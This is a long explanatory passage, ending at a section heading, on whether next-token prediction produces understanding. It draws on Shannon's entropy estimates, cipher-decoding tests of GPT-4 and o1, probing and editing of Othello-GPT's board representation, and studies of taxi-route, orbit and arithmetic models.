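In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how predictable English is by showing people the beginning of an unfamiliar passage and having them guess the next character until they were right. The numbers of guesses contain the same information as the passage, because a reader's identical twin would make the same guesses and could use the numbers to reconstruct the text. Shannon could therefore use how often readers were right on the first, second or later guess to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English, the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach.

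He also calculated how far simple counts would take a predictor, using an alphabet of 26 letters and a space:

| What the predictor uses | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.76 |
| Frequencies of single characters | 4.03 |
| Frequencies of pairs | 3.32 |
| Frequencies of triples | 3.1 |
| Frequencies of words | 2.14 |
| A human reader's knowledge, with about 100 characters of context | between 0.6 and 1.3 |

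Word frequencies alone cut the figure by 2.62 bits. The human reader cut it by 3.46 to 4.16 bits, so on these estimates word frequencies account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the human reduction. The reader's other knowledge, including grammar and what the passage was about, accounted for the rest.

By 1996 a program that counted sequences of characters had reached 1.46 bits per character. In 2011 Collobert and colleagues asked whether a network could learn grammar "and the nature of the world" from the difference of about 0.2 bits per character between such programs and people.

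### The last bits

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) argues that next-token prediction could teach a model deep knowledge. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote it shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, and describes training as a series of stages. A network that guesses characters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning which characters are common lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", takes it below 3. At around 2 bits, the network's sentences begin to make sense.

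After that the errors get rarer. Gwern's example is a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A network that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses 1 bit on the pronoun. The sentence has 73 characters, so this adds only 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. If a story calls a character alive and then dead ten sentences later, the error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that once the loss is low, what remains to be learned is causality, common sense and other people's intentions. He expects a large enough network to switch from memorising sums to calculating them, as Nanda's small one did, because no table could hold all the arithmetic on the internet.

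The argument is persuasive for a predictor that has removed every avoidable error, but weaker for one that has removed only most of them, because some of the remaining errors have nothing to do with reasoning. A network can lower its loss just as well by memorising thousands of hard-to-predict details, such as a minor official's middle name or an unusual misspelling that one writer always makes. Gwern himself says he never found the argument convincing in the abstract, since a network might keep absorbing "literal data and facts", or might need more text than exists before subtle skills produced a strong enough signal. GPT-3's abilities changed his mind, but he adds that, as far as he knows, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

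### What researchers have measured since

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played Shannon's game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds. On ordinary web text, the losses kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, but on poetry they levelled off. The models were therefore using information from thousands of characters earlier, a distance similar to that between a clue and a confession in a detective story.

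Using distant context to predict text doesn't always require deep knowledge, however. A web page may repeat a product name or a legal notice after several thousand characters, and a network can predict the repetition by copying. Scheibner and colleagues found that a growing share of tokens became almost certain as the context got longer, but either copying or reasoning could produce this pattern.

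Nor do the measurements show how close the models are to ideal prediction. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* gives the relevant formula, which in words is

$$\text{average loss} = \text{entropy of the text} + \text{distance from the ideal predictor}$$

Researchers can measure the loss, but they don't know the entropy. Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character works out to nearly 5 bits per token for one of the models, whose tokens averaged 4.79 characters. Scheibner and colleagues infer from one simple picture of long texts that the unpredictable part may be less than half a bit per character (about 2.4 bits per token). Depending on which estimate is right, the same measured loss could mean that a model has almost nothing left to learn or a great deal.

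They also compared each model's average uncertainty about the next token with its actual loss. With long contexts, the two agreed closely in three of the four models. A perfect predictor would show this agreement, but so would a forecaster who knew only how often it rained in a town, and gave a 30% chance of rain every day because it rained on 30% of days.

### What networks learn first

If easy regularities run out, networks should learn them before harder ones. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found this order in image classifiers. The networks first relied on simple statistics, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together, and only later used patterns that involve more pixels at once. Belrose and colleagues argue for the same order in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics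 of Increasing Complexity* (2024).

For text, Scheibner and colleagues trained one of their four models themselves. Its predictions from short contexts soon became almost as good as they would get, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. But even the finished models' predictions differed considerably from one another when the models had fewer than 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues think that models can do well on long texts while missing some of the short-range structure that comes from spelling and grammar. If so, networks tend to learn easy regularities first, but they don't finish learning them before starting on harder ones.

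In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or "quanta", and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the second most common skill is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. The first 10 skills then cover 94% of all uses, the first 100 cover 99.4% and the first 1,000 cover 99.94%. If every unlearned skill adds the same number of bits to the loss each time it is needed, the avoidable loss falls by a factor of about ten each time the network learns ten times as many skills. The average loss therefore declines smoothly, even if the network acquires each skill suddenly.

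This smooth decline is a power law, and the loss of real language models also follows one, though it is much flatter. Gwern projected that using a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3 would cut the loss by only about 30%. Michaud and colleagues used a language model's gradients to sort its predictions into skills and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills fitted the measured curve. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling* (2025) discusses a related explanation, in which the curve comes from the uneven frequencies of language. Shannon had used one description of this unevenness, Zipf's law, to estimate his figure for words. The law says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. "The" makes up about 7% of English text, and "of" about 3%.

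If a network learns skills in order of how often they are used in the text, the last bits of loss it removes depend on the rarest skills, which are not necessarily the deepest. It would learn a rare skill that requires reasoning only after every shallow skill that is more common. It would probably learn to track characters' beliefs fairly early, because so much writing is about people. It would learn to solve a murder from the solubility of a particular poison very late, and might never learn it.

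Frequency is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some skills depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. It also cites a finding by Kangaslahti and colleagues that sudden improvements on particular groups of examples can be invisible in the average loss. Someone who watched only the average might therefore be unable to tell when a network learned to solve murders, or whether it learned to at all.

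### Ciphers and likely answers

If a skill hardly affects the loss, next-token predictors should be bad at it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). One task was to decode a message in which each letter had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The rule is equally easy to apply to any message, so a system that followed it should decode sense and nonsense equally well.

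The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made unlikely sentences by replacing some of the words with improbable ones of the same length and shuffling the result, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly and 13% of the unlikely ones. When asked to reverse the order of the words, it scored 97% and 53% respectively. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a list of 1,000 words, so trouble with letters doesn't explain the errors.

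McCoy and colleagues had predicted this result from Bayes' rule. The best answer is the one that maximises

$$P(\text{coded message}\mid\text{answer})\times P(\text{answer})$$

Suppose a network has an imperfect grasp of the cipher, so that the correct but odd sentence seems to fit the coded message only 100 times better than a familiar sentence does. If the familiar sentence is 1,000 times more common in text, the network will prefer it by 10 to 1. A network with a perfect grasp of the cipher would give zero probability to every wrong sentence, however common it is.

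An ideal predictor would therefore not make these mistakes. They result from both the objective and imperfect training, and further learning would reduce the loss only slightly. Coded messages are rare, and those that people post online usually make sense when decoded, so a network that has partly learned the cipher and fills the gaps with plausible words will predict most of them quite well. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly says that failures of this kind follow directly from the training objective, but this explanation omits the role of imperfect learning.

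How common the task was also affected accuracy. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. By the working definition of understanding, these results show that GPT-4 did not reliably apply a general rule in unfamiliar cases. McCoy and colleagues claim only that such cases are harder for language models, and note that better prompts can raise the scores considerably. Both models had also received post-training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of next-token prediction. The researchers attribute the errors to pretraining because it is by far the longer phase, which is a plausible but indirect argument.

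### After training for reasoning

The same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely answers and 47% of those with the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both sets, but its gap between the two was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38.

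The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. A difference reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i". Rare versions also sometimes took more tokens even when accuracy was about the same. o1 made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning reduces the sensitivity to probability but may not remove it. They suggest that this sensitivity could arise either when the model writes out its steps or when it chooses between possible lines of reasoning.

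These scores come from 2023 and 2024 systems and don't measure what current systems can do. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, provide related evidence from small models in the newer Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. They gave the models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted. Each model consistently favoured particular shifts, even though the strings supported no answer over any other. The experiment doesn't show whether these preferences would override the evidence in a message that could be decoded.

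The evidence best supports the claim that next-token prediction favours skills that help often over skills that help rarely. It also supports the claim that a low loss doesn't guarantee understanding, since a network could fail at every murder mystery and every rare cipher without visibly raising its average loss. It doesn't support the claim that understanding is impossible, because solving the case still lowers the average loss, if only by 0.000033 bits per token, and a network may learn the necessary skill from text where that skill lowers the loss much more.

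## Whether board-game predictors track the board

Board games are a good place to test whether next-token prediction produces a world model. Nearly every token in a list of moves depends on the state of the board, whereas only a few tokens in a detective novel depend on who committed the murder. Tracking the board can therefore improve a network's predictions much more than tracking the murderer can. Researchers can also work out the true state of the board after each move and compare it with what they find inside the network.

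### Four grades of evidence

Evidence for a world model comes in four grades, each harder to obtain than the one before:

1. Researchers can read the state from the network's activity with a probe.
2. Changing the represented state changes the output as it should.
3. The states that the network's outputs imply fit together. The network treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state, and differently if they don't.
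4. The model carries over to new tasks.

The list doesn't include a high score on the original task, since a lookup table could achieve one. For the first grade, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) also requires the probe to be simple and the state to be easier to read from the network's activity than from its input. Otherwise the probe may have computed the state itself, or the state may already have been easy to read from the data.

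The best-studied case is a network that plays Othello. It can only continue lists of moves, so we can't use it to test whether what it learned carries over to new tasks.

### A network that saw only moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square. Each move must trap at least one straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

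Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token names a square, such as C5, and there are 60 tokens because nobody can play on the four centre squares. The network, Othello-GPT, was not given the rules, a representation of the board, or the fact that C5 is next to D5. In games outside its training data, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

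To check that the network hadn't memorised sequences of moves, the researchers trained it again without any games that open with C5. There are four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Games with different openings can still reach the same board. Suppose that Black plays C5, White plays C6 and Black plays D6. The occupied part of the board then looks like this:

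| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | – | – | – |
| C | – | Black | White | – |
| D | Black | Black | Black | – |
| E | White | Black | – | – |

The moves C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 lead to the same position, in which White can play only C4 or E6. The test rules out memorised games as an explanation, but the network's training games may have included many of the same boards, reached through other openings.

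### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the network's activity, were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer of the network. Probes with an extra layer of their own were wrong about only 1.7% at the network's best layer.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a worry that a probe this flexible might recover the list of moves from the network's activity, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board from the moves. A control makes this less likely, because the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25% on a network with random weights, even though that network's activity also carries some information about the moves.

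Interventions provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activity until the probe gave a different reading for one square, then looked at the network's predictions. In the position above, changing C6 from white to black would also let White play B7, trapping C6 and D5 against the white disc on E4. If the network uses the represented board, its top three predictions should then be C4, E6 and B7.

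The researchers made 1,000 such changes and counted the network's errors, which were legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. For another 1,000 changes, which produced boards no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. The network could not have memorized the right answers for these boards, because none of them could have occurred in training.

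### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes' failure was puzzling because linear probes work for many other properties of language models. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to predict the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these labels swap after every move.

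This is a sensible code for a network that has to predict both players' moves. The rules are the same for Black and White, so a move's legality depends on where "my" discs and "your" discs are. The code also explains why the first probes failed. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, then a disc is black when the two numbers multiply to +1, and no weighted sum of them gives the disc's color correctly in all four cases.

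Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, while those for black, white and empty reached only 75%. The researchers could also edit the board with a single addition to the network's activity. Pushing the activity in the direction for "mine" made the network treat a disc as belonging to the player about to move, and left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as with the more complicated method. Pushing it in the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left only 0.02 errors.

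The result strengthens the case that the network tracks the board, because a probe that only computes weighted sums is unlikely to work out a game of Othello by itself. It also shows that a probe may fail because of the categories the researchers chose. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) tried to rely less on such choices by using sparse autoencoders, which find recurring patterns in the network's activity without being given labels for them. The patterns included features for a square's colour and for how stable it was.

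Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that the network represents changes to the board as well as its state. A linear probe detected which discs the latest move had flipped, and editing this information changed the network's predicted moves.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board does not explain everything the network does. From about halfway through the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler cues when few empty squares are left. Yet editing the board representation in late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors instead of 1.988, so the network seems to use more than one method at the same time.

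### A rule for one line of the board

None of these experiments explains how the network works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), which reports an attempt to reverse-engineer the network, concludes that it probably combines many independent rules, each applying to a small part of the board. The evidence does not rule out that the network also has a single compact method.

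One of these rules depends on a single unit in the network. If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The other player moves next, so "yours" means the discs of the player who just played A4. The four squares form a straight line from the edge to the centre, and the rule amounts to a guess that the new disc has trapped the discs on that line.

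Suppose that Black has just played A4. Whether the guess is right depends on what was there before:

| Before Black plays A4 | Captured on this line | The rule's result |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 white, D4 black | B4 and C4 | Right about all three squares |
| B4 white, C4 black, D4 white | B4 | Wrong about D4 |
| B4, C4, D4 and E4 white, F4 empty | Nothing | Wrong about all three squares |

In the last case A4 must be legal for another reason, such as trapping a white disc on A5 against a black one on A6. The unit responds anyway, because its response depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on their colour. The report found that when the rule misfires, the network gets the colours right only in later layers, as other rules outweigh the mistake.

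The rule is therefore a heuristic that applies only to this line. The unit does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, although the same rules of Othello apply there.

The network uses a different kind of local rule to find legal moves. In the position after C5, C6 and D6, White can play E6 because E6 is empty, D6 is "yours" and C6 is "mine". There are 1,036 such patterns, each sufficient to make a particular move legal. The report found that units in three of the later layers could detect about 75% of them almost perfectly. These rules are just as narrow as the one for A4, but they are always correct, because each pattern includes the squares that make the move legal.

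### A world model, a set of heuristics, or both?

Goldstein and Levinstein describe the network as relying on both a model of the board and a patchwork of heuristics. They concede that thousands of narrow rules may make its behaviour "less psychological" than a few general principles would. They suggest that in cases like this a representation may be present but extremely complex and dependent on context.

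Yetman's account in *Representation in large language models* (2025) helps support this answer. On his account, a state that carries information and helps produce behaviour is a representation if it also makes that behaviour reliable when circumstances change slightly. Othello-GPT's board appears to do this, and the account does not require the network to compute the board by a simple method.

A sceptic can accept that the network represents the board but deny that it understands the game. One principle governs every capture in Othello. If the network has learned that principle separately for each line, it has missed what the lines have in common. Kumar and colleagues would call such a representation fractured. The network also makes occasional mistakes that a short program with the rules never would.

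The sceptic can also question how unfamiliar the test positions were. Twenty million games of about 60 moves contain roughly 1.2 billion predictions, or more than a million for each of the 1,036 patterns. Even a board that no legal game can reach consists of small patterns that appeared many times in training. A harder test would be to remove every training game in which a disc on A4 captures along the line to D4, then see whether the network can predict moves after such a capture. It might succeed if it had learned a general principle of capture, but would probably fail if it had only learned each line separately.

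But a model that seems to follow many narrow rules may still be using a general method. One reader of the reverse-engineering report replied that even a compact program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If those checks ran at once, as they do in a transformer, an observer might mistake them for a collection of unrelated rules. Another reader pointed out that the network can't update its finished board after each move. By the time a layer has completed the board for one move, the same layer is also completing it for the next, so the result arrives too late to use. Updating the board move by move would take up to 60 steps in sequence, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so approximate rules that correct one another may be close to the best it can do.

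This reply explains why the network needs many local checks, but it doesn't show that a general principle generated them. On present evidence, Othello-GPT represents the game's states well but represents how they change in a more piecemeal way. It therefore has a partial world model, computed with the help of heuristics. Under the working definition, that counts as some understanding of Othello, because the network uses the structure of the board correctly on boards that were not in its training data. This refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never produce understanding in any domain.

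### What later studies found

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the probing to seven language models and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board. This makes it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to one network, but it offers little evidence about how the networks compute the board.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for local rules throughout the network by trying to predict each unit's activity with a decision tree, a short series of tests such as whether D6 is "yours". In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. The network still found legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced units like these with the trees' predictions, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the units instead.

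They then switched off the units for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The trees therefore describe the units roughly correctly, but in most positions the move kept much of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting moves that their method misses.

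Some of these may be more general. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested capture rules that each specify a direction and how many discs to flip before the line reaches one of the capturing player's discs. Singh and colleagues credit Maar with finding mechanisms that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board, which short lists of conditions don't capture. If they are right, "bag of heuristics" doesn't fully describe the network.

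*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned an internal model of the rules as well as the board. The evidence for a model of the board is much stronger. Whether the network has learned the rules depends on whether a large number of special cases can count as a rule.

### Do the implied boards fit together?

A network may represent each board fairly well and still make different predictions after two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Othello-GPT should give the same probabilities after C5, C6, D6 as after D6, C6, C5, because the board and the player to move are the same. Its low error rate suggests that it is usually consistent, but this evidence is indirect because the error rate counts only the network's top prediction. If that prediction were C4 after both sequences, it would be correct both times, even if the network gave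 E6 half the probability after one sequence and none after the other.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a stricter standard. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence, including sequences an opponent picks to cause a mistake. None of the chess networks they trained on four objectives met this standard. Othello-GPT doesn't meet it either, since even on ordinary games it chooses an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. If these mistakes were spread evenly, about one 60-move game in 170 would contain one.

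Soundness is a demanding test, since even people who understand chess sometimes try to make illegal moves. A failure shows that a network's model of the board is imperfect, not that it has none. The imperfection still matters in practice, because a network that is accurate on typical games may be unreliable on unusual ones.

The model's accuracy also depends on its training games. Li and colleagues trained another copy of their network on championship games. It chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. The championship collection held only about 140,000 games, so having less data may explain part of the difference. Skilled players also avoid many legal moves, and a network trained only on their games has trouble distinguishing illegal moves from bad ones. Balogh and Jelasity note that Vafa and colleagues also found that networks learn a game's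 true structure better from random games than from skilled ones.

### How Othello differs from text

Natural text resembles the championship games more than the random ones, because people write with a purpose and leave out most of what they could have said. But an Othello board has only 64 squares with three possible values each, and the list of moves determines its state completely. A news report conveys only a small part of the situation it describes, and it may be mistaken. Text can also contain lies, ambiguous words and conflicting beliefs about the same situation, none of which occur in Othello move lists.

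Tracking the state also helps prediction far more often in Othello than in the 100,000-token detective novel. Suppose that 32 squares are empty and 8 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. A predictor with information only about which squares are empty has a loss of log₂ 32, or 5 bits, on the next move, while one with information about the legal moves has a loss of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Tracking the board reduces the loss by 2 bits on a single token, whereas solving the murder reduced it by about 3.3 bits over the whole novel. Success in Othello is therefore weak evidence that a network will learn to represent things that affect its predictions so rarely.

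In other respects, text makes the task easier than move lists do. The move lists don't include discs, colours or lines, so Othello-GPT had to infer all of them from the order of 60 arbitrary symbols. Books state many facts directly, explain the rules of games and describe what would have happened if someone had moved differently. They also describe the same event in several ways, which lets a network check one account against another.

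It is also unclear how far results from Othello apply to the physical world. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the game's rules are essentially a grammar, which allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. They doubt that modelling one is enough to show that a language model represents physical causes. A network could learn which squares a player may choose next without learning why a cup breaks when it falls.

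## Accurate prediction from wrong or partial models: taxi routes, orbits and addition

Othello-GPT predicts moves well and represents the board fairly well, but accurate predictions don't always come with an accurate model. Researchers have trained networks to give directions around Manhattan and to predict the paths of planets, and have studied how language models add two-digit numbers. The networks mostly give right answers, but some rely on something very unlike a street map, a law of gravity or the addition taught in schools.

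### Directions without a consistent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote routes between them as lists of tokens. Each list gives the starting intersection, the destination and then a compass direction for every stretch of street. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next token, without giving them the map of 4,580 intersections. They trained one on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

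All three networks chose a legal turn almost every time. Given a new start and destination, they produced a complete legal route in 96% to 99% of cases, and 97% of the routes from the first network were the shortest possible. A linear probe also identified the current corner from each network's activity at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect 4 to show that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model understands a game. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the position, will name a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two positions can allow exactly the same moves for hundreds of turns before their differences affect which moves are legal. A good test therefore has to compare longer continuations.

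The researchers test whether a network treats two routes to the same corner as leading to the same place. They pick a corner, a destination and two routes to that corner. The legal ways to continue to the destination are the same after both routes, so the network should accept the same ones. A network accepts a continuation if it gives each direction in the sequence a probability above 0.01. Suppose one route reaches the corner from the south and the other from the east. If the network accepts "north, north, west" after the first route but not after the second, it has treated the corner as two different places.

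The researchers also compare routes to different corners, where some continuations are legal from one corner and illegal from the other. They measure how many of the differences the network draws are real, and how many of the real differences it draws. A score of 1 is perfect in every column:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same corner treated alike | Differences drawn that are real | Real differences drawn |
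|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguished different corners almost perfectly, but it treated the same corner inconsistently half the time. The other two networks did badly on every part of the test. Some of their scores in the last column may be misleadingly low, because training on shortest routes teaches a network to give legal but wasteful turns a low probability.

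Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is arbitrary. The test counts a difference if a direction has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after the other, although these predictions are almost the same. The test also applies only to worlds with a finite number of states. Their chess test, in which an opponent tries to provoke illegal moves, avoids both problems. One of their networks, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves the network rated most likely. The figure rose to 67% against random legal moves and 97% against moves chosen to cause a mistake.

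### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their program kept the real corners and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false street only when a route would not otherwise fit. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below. To check whether a network with a correct map could produce something similar through occasional slips, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew a map from those. The second map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

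They then forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with other legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the network trained on shortest routes completed a legal route 69% of the time, down from 99%. With 10% replaced, it did so 8% of the time. The random-walk network, whose routes had produced the impossible map, still succeeded 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, so an inconsistent map doesn't rule out robustness to detours. Random walks often stray from the best route, which gives practice with detours, but this network also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route network.

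This failure occurs when prediction is nearly perfect. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network would recover the map, in their sense, if it allowed all the legal turns and no others after every possible sequence. The proof supports the argument about ideal predictors, but it offers little reassurance about a network that is right almost every time, because rare errors can be enough to make its map incoherent.

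### From orbits to forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His description predicted where planets would be, but it said nothing about forces. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to many other problems too:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

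The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. The predictions of a transformer trained on these tokens accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new systems. The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to output forces, using a few correct examples. Many rules can fit a few examples, so a network's outputs in other cases show which rules it tends to learn. A network that already represented masses and distances should have learned Newton's rule easily.

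It did not. After fine-tuning on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The researchers repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to the results, which means searching for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

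in which distance has no effect at all. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that bases each guess on the two most similar examples. Its predictions led back to Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information for a learner that had the right quantities.

The network got the forces wrong even in tests that did not require it to represent a planet's mass. It may have had no reason to represent that mass, because the simulated planets were too light to move their sun and the researchers left out the planets' pull on each other, so a planet's mass did not affect its path. The solar-system test removed the effect of mass by scaling the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1. The larger test included two correct forces from every new system, so only the distance still varied. The researchers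 also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths. The formula they recovered from it, m₁ divided by eʳ, was still wrong.

The five formulas are weaker evidence, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule. The network may not have been using five laws, or any law.

### Kepler's model or Newton's?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) blames the way the 2025 study presented the data. Each of the 7,000 intervals began as an unrelated token, so the network had to learn from scratch that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, its tokens matched the true coordinates only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent position precisely can't work out distance, which it needs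 to work out the force.

They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks predict the next position rather than choosing a token. Their internal representations depended on how many earlier positions they were given. With 100, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, and Liu and colleagues call these networks Keplerian. With only two, the probes could recover the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well, and they call these networks Newtonian.

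The effect of the shorter view is easy to explain. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

$$x_{t+1}\approx 2x_t-x_{t-1}+a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of the sun's pull, where a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. To predict the curve from only two positions, a network needs something equivalent to a. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and predict the next position along it.

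The Keplerian networks also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training only for accurate prediction would therefore favour the ellipse, even if the developer hoped to find Newton's law.

This work shows that transformers can represent forces, but it doesn't show that they discover the law of gravity. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not extract a formula or change the represented force to see whether the predictions changed too. The sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the networks could not have learned how force depends on it. Liu and colleagues describe Keplerian prediction as "effectively memorizing the training distribution", which seems too harsh. An ellipse is part of the real structure of an orbit, so by the working definition, a network that fits ellipses to new orbits understands something about orbits, even if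 it understands nothing about forces.

### Many narrow rules for arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four language models not fine-tuned on arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, it traced the answers largely to about 200 units in each of the 16 middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the units there. Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one unit responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Several others respond to other patterns, and each of these units raises the score of 158 a little.

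To test this account, the researchers switched off all the units for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model got some sums wrong because the rules together gave the correct answer less support, not because too few rules applied. More rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

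They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training. Its rules accumulated gradually, whereas the small network that learned modular addition had first memorised answers and then switched to calculating them. The rules were already Pythia's main method at the earliest stage the researchers examined, when it had just become good at arithmetic.

### Adding 36 and 59 on four circles

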